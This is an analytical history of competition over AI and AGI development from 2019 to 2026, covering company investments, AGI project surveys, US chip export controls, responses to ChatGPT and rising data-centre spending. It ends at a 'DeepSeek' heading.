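Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so much of the money was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. Instead, it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

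Microsoft's own reasons became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. In *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange from June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain as a contest to perform game-playing stunts. He had changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own version of BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though it could follow Google's design. By then, Google had had BERT for at least six months. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML [machine learning] scale" and wrote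 that he was "very, very worried".

Along with the OpenAI founders' emails, this email is some of the best evidence of a race between companies before ChatGPT, because in it a senior executive justified an investment by pointing to a rival's lead. Confino (2024) says the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's AI investment, but Nadella's reply suggests that he already favoured the deal, since he praised the email for explaining "why I want us to do this". In the legible parts of the email, Scott worried about Google's search results and Gmail's automatic sentence completion, and did not mention AGI. Microsoft was racing Google to build better language models, and it invested in an AGI laboratory because that laboratory knew how to build them.

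OpenAI's new direction also led to the founding of a competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021. Its founders included four of the scaling paper's ten authors and the GPT-3 paper's first two. Amodei later said the group believed that more computing power would keep improving the models, but that size alone would not make them safe. Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022.

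Anthropic trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. A company in an all-out race would probably have released it. But Anthropic, founded by people who left OpenAI partly over safety, was still a new rival to OpenAI and needed the same expensive chips.

OpenAI also became less open in this period. It had shared most of its work in 2017, but it offered GPT-3 through a paid service and did not publish the model's parameters. According to Tamkin and colleagues, participants in the October 2020 meeting noted that restricting access in this way made misuse easier to control. Keeping the parameters private also protected OpenAI's lead and let it sell access, so the decision is weak evidence that competition had changed its behaviour.

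### Counting the AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45, mostly in universities and companies and mostly in the United States. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72.

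Most of the increase came from better searching. Both surveys drew on academic papers, AGI conference proceedings and web searches, but in 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When they applied the wider search to 2017 as far as they could, they found 70 projects for that year, so the real growth over three years was about two projects.

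Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, in the previous three years. They recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military links and attention to safety, and whether it shared its code.

| | Active in 2017 (recounted) | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 70 | 72 |
| In private or public companies | 38 | 45 |
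| In academic institutions | 21 | 15 |
| With identifiable military links | 10 | 9 |

Companies were replacing universities, as one would expect when research becomes more expensive, but most of the newly found companies were small, so cost was probably not the main cause. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the academic decline mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work.

Of the 72 projects, 32 were based in the United States, 5 in China and 4 in the United Kingdom. American organisations took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence, which the researchers took as a sign of more cooperation than competition. This reading is generous because they counted a company's foreign office as a partnership. Baidu, for example, had a laboratory in California to hire people who might otherwise have worked for Google.

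The finding on military links is more useful for judging whether states were racing. The researchers found links in only nine projects, even though they counted a research grant from a military agency as a link. Most of the nine did basic research. Two, Cyc and Soar, also had practical military applications, but these only modestly improved existing capabilities. The researchers saw no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. However, they could rule out military links for only two projects and could not tell for the other 61. A survey of public documents would also not detect a secret programme.

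A count of projects also gives a hobbyist's project the same weight as DeepMind. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and only four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based attempts to simulate the brain. There were too many groups working only on deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) to examine, so the researchers left out those that did not say they were trying to build AGI, including Google Brain. This was a reasonable choice in 2020, but investment later went to deep learning.

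Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, later compiled a list of companies that have said they intend to build AGI, but it does not cover universities or small projects, so it cannot be used to update the count.

### Early arguments about the word "race"

Some researchers worried about the effects of calling AI a race before they agreed that there was one. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) argued that a real race could lead developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They also warned that talk of a race might do similar harm by persuading each side that it had no time for caution or cooperation, and so help to create a real race. They saw some basis for the rhetoric, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead.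 But they wanted AI researchers to help find a different way of describing the technology that encouraged collaboration.

OpenAI's charter, published two months later, took a different approach to the same problem by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a suitable project that came close to AGI first. OpenAI went further in its 2019 announcement of the for-profit company, telling investors that it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid such a race, even if they received nothing. It kept the promise while taking on shareholders, employees with equity and a corporate partner, all of whom would have had reasons to resist it.

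In June 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in his essay *AI Nationalism* that AI would inevitably lead states to compete. He expected AI to affect economic and military power so much that governments would protect their leading companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He asked whether Britain should buy DeepMind back from Google. Hogarth did not welcome this future and hoped that countries would eventually treat AI as a global public good. His prediction relied more on evidence of states' ambitions than of their actions.

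Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was unprepared for competition with China. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by working with allies to restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

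The commission often wrote of a race, though one unlike the race to the Moon. It described a long contest over many technologies and treated AGI as a minor topic. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, companies that stood to gain from more federal spending on AI. That is a reason to look for other evidence about China, though it doesn't make the commission's assessment wrong.

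Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked when a crash programme for AGI would be worthwhile for a government. They compared such a programme with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. At its peak, each took about 0.4% of US annual economic output, a share equal to around $80 billion in 2020. They argued that money on this scale helps only once researchers know enough to divide a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. A huge budget in 1932 would probably not have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know what to spend it on.

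They called the stage at which money would help the "runway". Governments might cooperate on AI for years before reaching it, since AGI would seem distant and they would gain little by breaking an agreement. Once a government thought that a few years of heavy spending would produce AGI, it would have a strong incentive to go first and reason to fear that others were trying to do the same. A calm period is therefore weak evidence of how states will behave later.

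Levin and Maas thought it most likely that the field had not reached the runway. No laboratory had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. There were also no credible rumours of a secret American or Chinese programme. These facts are good evidence of what companies and governments believed in 2020, but weaker evidence of whether they were right. Levin and Maas acknowledged the possibility that models like GPT-3 only needed to be much larger and that nobody with enough money had noticed. They also assumed that a crash programme would cost more than private companies could afford, but the largest technology companies disproved this within about five years.

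### The investment peak of 2021

The investment totals for these years suggest a much larger change than the survey of projects does. According to Stanford HAI, corporate investment in AI more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2021, then fell by 30% in a year.

| Billions of US dollars | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment | 79.6 | 103.3 | 221.9 | 360.7 | 253.3 |
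| Private investment | 43.1 | 58.2 | 73.8 | 145.4 | 113.0 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 21.9 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 175.4 | 121.4 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | 14.6 | 8.7 | 108.3 | 40.0 | 18.9 |

Acquisitions account for much of the peak. They rose by about $136 billion in 2021, almost as much as total investment did. Growth in private investment was roughly offset by a fall in minority stakes and public offerings. Most of the money spent on acquisitions went to the companies' previous owners.

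Private investment in AI doubled in 2021, but by Crunchbase's count, venture funding across all industries also nearly doubled that year, then fell by about a third in 2022. The US Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to nearly zero in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and kept them there for two years before raising them quickly. Private investment in AI fell less in 2022, by 22%, so investors may have kept some special enthusiasm for it. But the timing of the rise and fall fits changes in interest rates much better than it fits any event in AGI research.

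AGI developers received little of the total. Microsoft's $1 billion for OpenAI was about 1% of corporate investment in 2019, and the further $2 billion it reportedly put into OpenAI in 2021 would be less than 1% of that year's total. Anthropic's first round was about 0.03% of the total for 2021, and its second was 0.2% of the total for 2022. The second round came mainly from people whose wealth depended on the cryptocurrency boom. In March 2022 Microsoft completed its purchase of Nuance, known for software that transcribes doctors' notes, for $19.7 billion, nearly 20 times its first investment in OpenAI.

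These totals exclude DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million, which Google's parent company covered. AGI research became much more expensive in these years, but the most widely quoted investment figures barely reflected the increase.

### The October 2022 export controls

American policy towards Chinese technology had been hardening for several years. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei, and to several Chinese AI companies because of their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. These measures applied to particular people and companies.

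On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department introduced rules requiring American companies to get a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, to anyone in China. The government expected to refuse most applications. The rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology, parts for Chinese supercomputers and the tools for making advanced chips. American citizens and residents needed permission to help Chinese factories make advanced chips.

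The department gave military and human rights reasons. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve military planning and autonomous systems, and to monitor its own citizens. It did not give AGI as a reason. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had described a broader aim. He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips.

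The controls are strong evidence of rivalry between states, since the US government acted because of what China might do and accepted that American companies would lose sales. They are weaker evidence of a state race to AGI, because their direct effect was to slow China down, and in a race each side also speeds up. The CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August, came closer to this by providing about $52 billion for the American chip industry, but legislators were also responding to the pandemic's chip shortages and the country's dependence on factories in Taiwan.

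Whatever their purpose, the controls restricted the chips AGI developers most needed. Training a very large model requires connecting thousands of chips, so the rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others as well as how fast it could calculate. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with connections slow enough to comply. The Commerce Department extended the controls to the A800 a year later.

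## November 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and open competition among companies

OpenAI released a free chatbot called ChatGPT on its website on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the US government restricted chip sales to China. It ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model only modestly better than those programmers could already pay OpenAI to use, but now anyone could type a question and get a fluent answer. Altman said a million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

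Fear of rivals may have influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the journalist Kevin Roose, some OpenAI executives worried that another company would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, so staff built ChatGPT from an older model in about two weeks.

Other companies' reactions to ChatGPT are unusually well documented, because journalists obtained internal papers at the time and lawyers made more of them public when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026. Some decisions that look like responses to ChatGPT were made before its release.

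### Google's "code red"

Google could have released a similar product first. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, and had built a chatbot called LaMDA. But Google earned more than 80% of its revenue from advertising, and people who get a direct answer have little reason to click on an advertisement.

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the journalists Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Their evidence included an internal memo and an internal audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had redirected many groups to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments had been told to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May.

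According to Khaleej Times, a slide presentation from the following weeks described Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google set up a fast-track process, the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check that products are fair and ethical to approve them sooner. It also intended to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back to review the plans.

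The emails among OpenAI's founders show many responses to a rival but little sacrifice for speed, whereas Google's slides show the company responding to a rival and making sacrifices for speed. However, Google feared losing its search business, not a contest to build AGI. Some of the products were probably under way before ChatGPT, since executives were reviewing plans for them less than two weeks after its release. In January, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts, so anyone judging by headcount would have concluded that Google was retreating.

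Pichai later denied declaring the code red himself, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), but Fortune (2023) pointed out that he didn't deny it had happened.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) mentioned no rival and presented Bard as the product of two years' work on LaMDA. The technology did come from that work, but the internal papers leave little doubt that Google hurried because of its rivals. Bard made a factual mistake about a space telescope in a promotional example, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. After Bard opened to the public in March, Pichai compared it to a "souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars. Google had a stronger model, PaLM,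 but had started with a small version of LaMDA because it needed less computing power and could serve more people.

The merger of Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, on 20 April is weaker evidence of a race. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that AI, and ultimately AGI, could transform society and that building it safely required "greater speed". Pichai wrote in the companion announcement, *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), that a single team would "significantly accelerate" progress. Neither named a competitor. People outside the company described the merger as an attempt to catch up, for instance Alba and Love (2023) in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*. They are probably right, given what Google had done since December, but both laboratories needed thousands of chips, so Google also had a reason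 to merge them whatever its rivals did.

The new unit's first large project became Gemini, a family of models that handle images and sound as well as text. In December 2025 Altman declared his own "code red" over Gemini, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

### Microsoft's $10 billion

Judging by its timing, Microsoft's third investment in OpenAI looks like a response to ChatGPT. The two companies announced it on 23 January 2023 (Microsoft, 2023; OpenAI, 2023). Microsoft called it a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" but gave no sum. Quartz (2026) puts it at $10 billion.

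But Microsoft had decided on the investment, or come close to deciding, well before ChatGPT. The companies were reportedly in "advanced talks" by October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Documents for prospective investors showed that the deal was meant to close by the end of that year, according to The Star's *Microsoft in talks to invest $10 billion in ChatGPT-owner OpenAI* (2023). The trial in May 2026 produced evidence of an even earlier date. In an April 2022 email reported by GeekWire, written as Microsoft prepared to invest the $10 billion, its chief executive, Nadella, said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. In the early 1980s IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft grew into the more powerful company.

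So the rival Nadella worried about was Microsoft's own partner, OpenAI. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* calls the investment a "survival bet". Microsoft also expected to make money. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes that figure as a target. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. He also said that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams went without scarce computing power.

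Nadella was much less guarded after ChatGPT. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* quotes him announcing at the launch of the new Bing on 7 February that "a race starts today". He told an interviewer that he wanted Google to come out and dance, and people to know that "we made them dance", according to Fortune (2023). These remarks plainly express rivalry, but he was talking about search engines, and an executive launching a product has a reason to make the contest sound exciting. By the end of the year he was calling his remarks "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google's slides are better evidence because Google did not write them for the public.

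### Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had released two chatbots before ChatGPT. BlenderBot attracted little notice, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. According to The New York Times (2023), about six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told Mark Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology, and that websites like Facebook could become extinct if it didn't. In late January 2023, Zuckerberg told executives that he would reorganise parts of the company and move hundreds of employees.

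The immediate result was the release of LLaMA, a language model that Meta's researchers in Paris had nearly finished. Meta's lawyers and policy staff objected that bad actors might use it and that regulators were already watching the company. Zuckerberg overruled them and released the model to researchers in February. Within days, someone posted it on a public message board. Three days after the release, Zuckerberg announced a new product group to "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023).

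The account of the lunch and the meeting relies on unnamed people, but the public events fit it. ChatGPT seems to have swayed an internal argument at Meta about whether to release LLaMA, though it did not cause Meta to build the model. Meta's aim at this stage was also to improve its products. Zuckerberg did not say until January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence, for which it would have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year.

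Anthropic had held Claude back in 2022 because it did not want to speed up the development of AI. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models was now smaller. This was a less dramatic response than Google's. Once OpenAI had released a comparable model, holding Claude back did little for safety and lost Anthropic customers.

Musk registered a new company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023 and announced it in July. He presented it as an alternative to OpenAI and Google, and according to Quartz he testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment was a turning point in his view of OpenAI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists xAI with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies founded specifically to develop AGI. Three of those four exist at least partly because someone distrusted an earlier one, which is the strongest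 sign in this period of a race to AGI rather than for search traffic or advertising.

### The public debate about AGI

ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, but most people used it for homework and emails and didn't see it as a step towards AGI. Serious debate about AGI began in March 2023.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft posted *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described experiments with an early version of the model. They asked it to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes, draw a unicorn using a programming language meant for diagrams, and explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It did all three, and they concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete AGI.

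Critics noted that Bubeck and his colleagues worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests on the same version of GPT-4. OpenAI had also not disclosed the model's training data, so it was difficult to know whether the data included similar problems. Bubeck and his colleagues admitted that their approach was informal. Later that year, DeepMind's researchers rated such chatbots "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI on their scale. Still, scientists at a large company had now applied the term AGI to an existing product, which few had done before.

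An open letter from the Future of Life Institute was also dated 22 March. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that developers were in an "out-of-control race". Nearly 2,000 people had signed by the end of March, and more than 30,000 eventually did. Most of them had no inside knowledge, so the letter is better evidence that people believed in a race than that there was one.

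The companies' responses are more useful evidence. Pichai told The New York Times that the message was "worth being out there" but would not commit Google to slowing down. He also described "whiplash" from some people urging Google to move faster and others urging it to be more careful. No leading developer announced a pause. Musk signed the letter 13 days after registering xAI. One would expect this behavior in a race that people would prefer not to run, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind, but equally if they thought the letter was wrong.

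On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Aguirre notes that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed it, and takes this as a reason for alarm because the people building the technology agreed that it could be catastrophic. Signing was easy because the statement did not commit anyone to stop anything, and all three companies continued to train larger models. Some critics suspected that the companies wanted to make their products sound powerful, or to invite regulation that small competitors could not afford.

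On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which some at OpenAI thought might be a step towards AGI, though other journalists disputed that the board ever received the warning. The report led many people to see the affair as a fight over how fast to build AGI, but a law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not a disagreement over safety or the pace of development.

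The dismissal does show that a non-profit board could do little to restrain a company when a competitor was willing to hire the whole staff. Competition also influenced the choice of new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion, and the board was free to ignore it.

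### Attention rises while investment falls

Most counts of attention from 2023 measure interest in ChatGPT or in AI generally. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, people had viewed English Wikipedia's article on ChatGPT 49.5 million times in 2023 by late November, more than any other article. The 2024 AI Index counted mentions of AI on the earnings calls of 394 of the 500 largest American companies in 2023, up from 266 the year before.

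Public interest in AGI is harder to measure from searches, because "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income, a US tax term. Americans search for the tax term mostly in the months before returns are due in April. GPT-4, the "Sparks" paper and the pause letter all came out in those months of 2023, so a peak in March or April could have either cause. Counting searches for "artificial general intelligence" avoids this problem but misses everyone who uses the abbreviation. Page views of the Wikipedia article on AGI are a better measure, since the tax term has its own article.

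Investment did not rise with public attention. Global corporate investment in AI fell by a fifth in 2023 and only returned to its 2022 level in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. PitchBook, which tracks private deals, published a separate count of venture investment in AGI research. *AGI Research* (Javaheri, 2024) gives PitchBook's figures up to 27 September 2024.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
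| Corporate investment in AI (billions of US dollars) | 360.7 | 253.3 | 201.0 | 253.0 |
| of which private investment | 145.4 | 113.0 | 104.3 | 151.5 |
| of which mergers and acquisitions | 175.4 | 121.4 | 82.3 | 92.2 |
| Venture deals in AGI research (billions of US dollars) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 16.6 | 15.9, to September |
| Number of those deals | 11 | 23 | 41 | 39, to September |

Three-quarters of the fall in AI investment in 2023 came from mergers and acquisitions. Private investment in AI fell by only 8%, even though the US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates above 5%. By comparison, venture funding across all industries fell by 38%, according to Crunchbase.

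Private investment in AI shifted towards companies working on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. The 2024 edition of the AI Index put investment in generative AI at $25.2 billion in 2023, about eight times as much as in 2022. All other private investment in AI must then have fallen by more than a quarter.

The total also excludes the reactions of Google and Meta, because it counts investment deals and not internal changes, such as Pichai moving engineers from one project to another. Microsoft's $10 billion deal was included, but it was only about 5% of the year's corporate investment.

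PitchBook's series is the closest measure of investment in AGI research. It shows a clear jump in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, more than the totals for 2021 and 2022 combined. Measured against Stanford HAI's figures for private investment in AI, the share going to AGI research rose from about 1% in 2022 to about 16% in 2023. The comparison is rough because the two databases classify companies differently.

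PitchBook's figures warrant caution. Its list of AGI companies includes Databricks, which mainly sells software for storing and analysing business data. It also dates a $6.5 billion round for OpenAI to July 2024, although Javaheri writes elsewhere in the same brief that OpenAI was still in talks about it. If the 2024 total includes that round, the deals completed by September came to about $9.4 billion, well below the pace of 2023. Most of that was a $6 billion round for xAI, which wanted the money for 100,000 Nvidia chips.

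Javaheri described a "broader arms race for AI supremacy" and pointed to large companies poaching staff from the start-ups they invested in. He also said spending might shift from venture deals to data centres built with borrowed money. The shift to data centres had already begun.

### Capital expenditure in 2024

The table below gives the capital expenditure of the four American companies that build the most data centres. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its figures are sums of calendar quarters. Meta's figures include some lease payments.

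| Billions of US dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Microsoft | 24.8 | 35.2 | 55.6 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Total | 151.9 | 148.3 | 230.3 |

Total spending fell slightly in 2023, while executives were declaring code reds and talking of a race. Amazon was building fewer warehouses after the pandemic and Meta was cutting costs. Only Microsoft increased its spending sharply. Data centres take years to plan and build, and Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so one would expect a delay even if every company had decided to race in December 2022.

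The total then rose by 55% in 2024, and investors began to ask whether the spending would earn a return. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia calculated in June that AI would have to earn about $600 billion a year to justify what companies were spending on it, far more than it was earning. Executives defended the spending without claiming to know that AI would earn that much. On 23 July Pichai told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He explained that if Google built too many data centres, it could use them for something else.

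Zuckerberg said much the same that month. He told investors on a call that he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than too late, because new projects take so long. In an interview he said that many companies might be overbuilding, but that each was acting rationally, because a company that fell behind would be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years.

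Pichai's argument would make sense even for a company with no competitors, provided it was unsure of future demand and could reuse the buildings. Zuckerberg's depends on having rivals, because it is about the risk of falling behind them. He was also describing something close to the overspending in a patent race.

Microsoft's executives explained the spending more simply, telling investors in 2024 that customers wanted more AI computing than the company could supply. That demand would have led Microsoft to add capacity even if Google had done nothing. Demand and competition with Google probably both drove the spending, and the capital expenditure figures cannot separate them.

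### From Bletchley to a proposed Manhattan Project

Governments had mostly watched the companies until the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and promised to work together on the risks. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test such models.

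Governments cooperated on AI safety while competing over chips. They agreed at the summit on the dangers of AI, which suggests that they were not in an all-out race. But the declaration was not binding, and China did not join a narrower agreement on testing models before their release. The US government had also tightened its chip controls two weeks before the summit.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety research team that April, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that governments would soon have to take over AGI development. He measured progress by effective computing power, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently developers use it, and which he estimated was growing about tenfold a year. He compared OpenAI's models to a preschool child at the start of the previous four years of growth and a clever secondary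 school pupil at the end, and argued that another four years would make AGI plausible by 2027. In his view, AI systems could then do AI research and fit a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months might decide which country was stronger.

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and urged it to stop Chinese spies from stealing the companies' work in the meantime. He wrote, "The free world's very survival will be at stake." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) quote this passage in *Against racing to AGI* as the essence of the case for racing, and note that his essays have reportedly been influential in American policy circles. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his forecasts, so he stood to gain if others came to share them.

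Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, it matters greatly which country that is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, each country does best by racing alone and worst by holding back alone. Each should therefore race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

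In 2024, evidence was thinnest for the fourth assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that believing it can make it true, because a country that starts to race gives its rival a reason to race too. They do not think a race to AGI was under way even in 2025, partly because they count an actor as racing only if its main motive for speeding up AI is to reach AGI before others. Google's code red, which was about search, would not meet that definition.

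On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation was first on the commission's list and involved long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely found little in the commission's report to support this claim. Three days before the report was published, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

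The commission's recommendation was the clearest American call for a state race to AGI up to that point, because an official body was asking for a "Manhattan Project" by name and in the language of a race. Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk nine years earlier, but in a private email. The commission can only advise, and Congress had set up no such programme by the end of the year. The money was already coming from companies. Levin and Maas estimated that a crash programme on the scale of the original Manhattan Project would cost around $80 billion a year. In 2024, the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta was nearly three times that, though not all of it was on AI.

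## 2025 and 2026: spending by the companies

The four companies' capital expenditure rose by another 64% in 2025, and they forecast more than $700 billion for 2026. Corporate investment in AI grew faster, by 130% to $581.7 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That was 61% above the previous peak in 2021. Investment in privately held AI companies rose by 128% to $344.7 billion and included 28 rounds of more than $1 billion, up from 15 in 2024.

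Acquisitions made up about half of the total in 2021 but 37% in 2025, so more of the money reached companies that could spend it on chips and staff. Cheap capital also explains less of the rise than it did in 2021, since the US Federal Reserve kept interest rates at 3.5% or more throughout 2025. Investors' enthusiasm may explain some of the rise. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product.

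The largest funding rounds grew again in 2026. In February, Anthropic raised $30 billion, and OpenAI announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Together they equal about 40% of all private investment in AI in 2025.

The next table continues the 2024 capital expenditure figures. The 2026 forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald (2026), who compiles them from the companies' statements to investors.

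| Billions of US dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in January | 2026, forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83.0 | 131.8 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 52.5 | 91.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 55.6 | 83.1 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 39.2 | 72.2 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 230.3 | 378.5 | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's 2026 figures include long-term leases, but its 2025 figure does not. Including them would add about $35 billion, bringing the four companies' 2025 spending to about $413 billion, and the October forecasts would then imply growth of about three-quarters. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 spending at more than $150 billion, but this looks like a mistake, since Alphabet's accounts show $91.4 billion.

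In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Google told investors to expect spending to rise again in 2027. Spending at Oracle, a smaller cloud company, has grown faster from a lower base. Oracle spent $21 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2025, and that December it forecast about $50 billion for the following year.

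Much of this money buys chips. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. By 2025 it equalled 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 350,000 H100s that Zuckerberg promised for Meta by the end of 2024 would be 2% of that. Capacity has grown faster than spending, partly because newer chips do more work per dollar.

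### DeepSeek

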